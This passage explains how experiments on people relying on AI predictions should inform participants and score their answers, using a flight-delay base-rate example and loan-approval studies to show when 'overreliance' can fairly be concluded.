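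One of their examples is an imagined experiment in which an AI predicts flight delays. Participants lose $0.50 whenever they book a flight that is delayed or turn down one that isn't. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are delayed. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones:

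| Flights delayed, out of 100 | Flights the AI calls delayed | How many of those are really delayed | Best response when the AI says "delayed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 8 (31%) | Book |
| 50 | 50 | 40 (80%) | Don't book |

Participants who rejected the AI's warning would be right in the first case and wrong in the second, even though they would receive the same instructions in both. Researchers who found that explanations made people follow more wrong predictions couldn't conclude that those people were relying on the AI too much.

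Hullman, Kale and Hartline examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Their standard applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of the 39 (18%) gave participants enough information in every condition, and another three did so in some conditions. Four didn't report enough detail to tell. Only seven of the 39 clearly used the same scoring to pay participants and to analyse their answers. Studies published since 2021 may do better.

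When a study meets the standard, researchers can ask where people went wrong. People may have had the wrong idea of how common delays are, missed information on the screen, given it too much or too little weight, or known the odds and still chosen badly. Telling people what an explanation is for seems most likely to help those who miss information on the screen, so an experiment on stated purpose would benefit from questions that distinguish this error from the others.

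The standard also affects what counts as overreliance. Fok and Weld object to judging it by how each case turns out. In their example, two loan applicants have identical files, and the AI gives the same advice on both. If the loan officer follows the advice and one applicant repays while the other defaults, judging by outcomes makes her reliance appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the AI was more likely to be right than she was, given what she knew.

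A randomised comparison can show that an explanation changed people's decisions even if the study falls short of the standard set by Hullman and colleagues. In the loan study by Goyal and colleagues, charts lowered the approval rate for women relative to men, but the first-round instructions hadn't said that the researchers would judge participants by approval rates. By that standard, the change counts as an effect of the charts, not an error by the participants.

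One objection is that people at work rarely know such probabilities, so an experiment that provides them may be unrealistic. Hullman and colleagues answer that leaving them out doesn't recreate a real workplace, because participants don't bring their real goals and stakes into the laboratory. They guess what the researchers want, and their guesses differ. If participants have relevant knowledge of their own, researchers can ask for their judgement before showing the AI's output and include that judgement when calculating the best response.

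Giving participants facts they would otherwise lack can change the behaviour under study. If an experiment tells people how accurate the AI is, an explanation can add less, and the result may not apply to a bank that has never told its loan officers how often the model is right.
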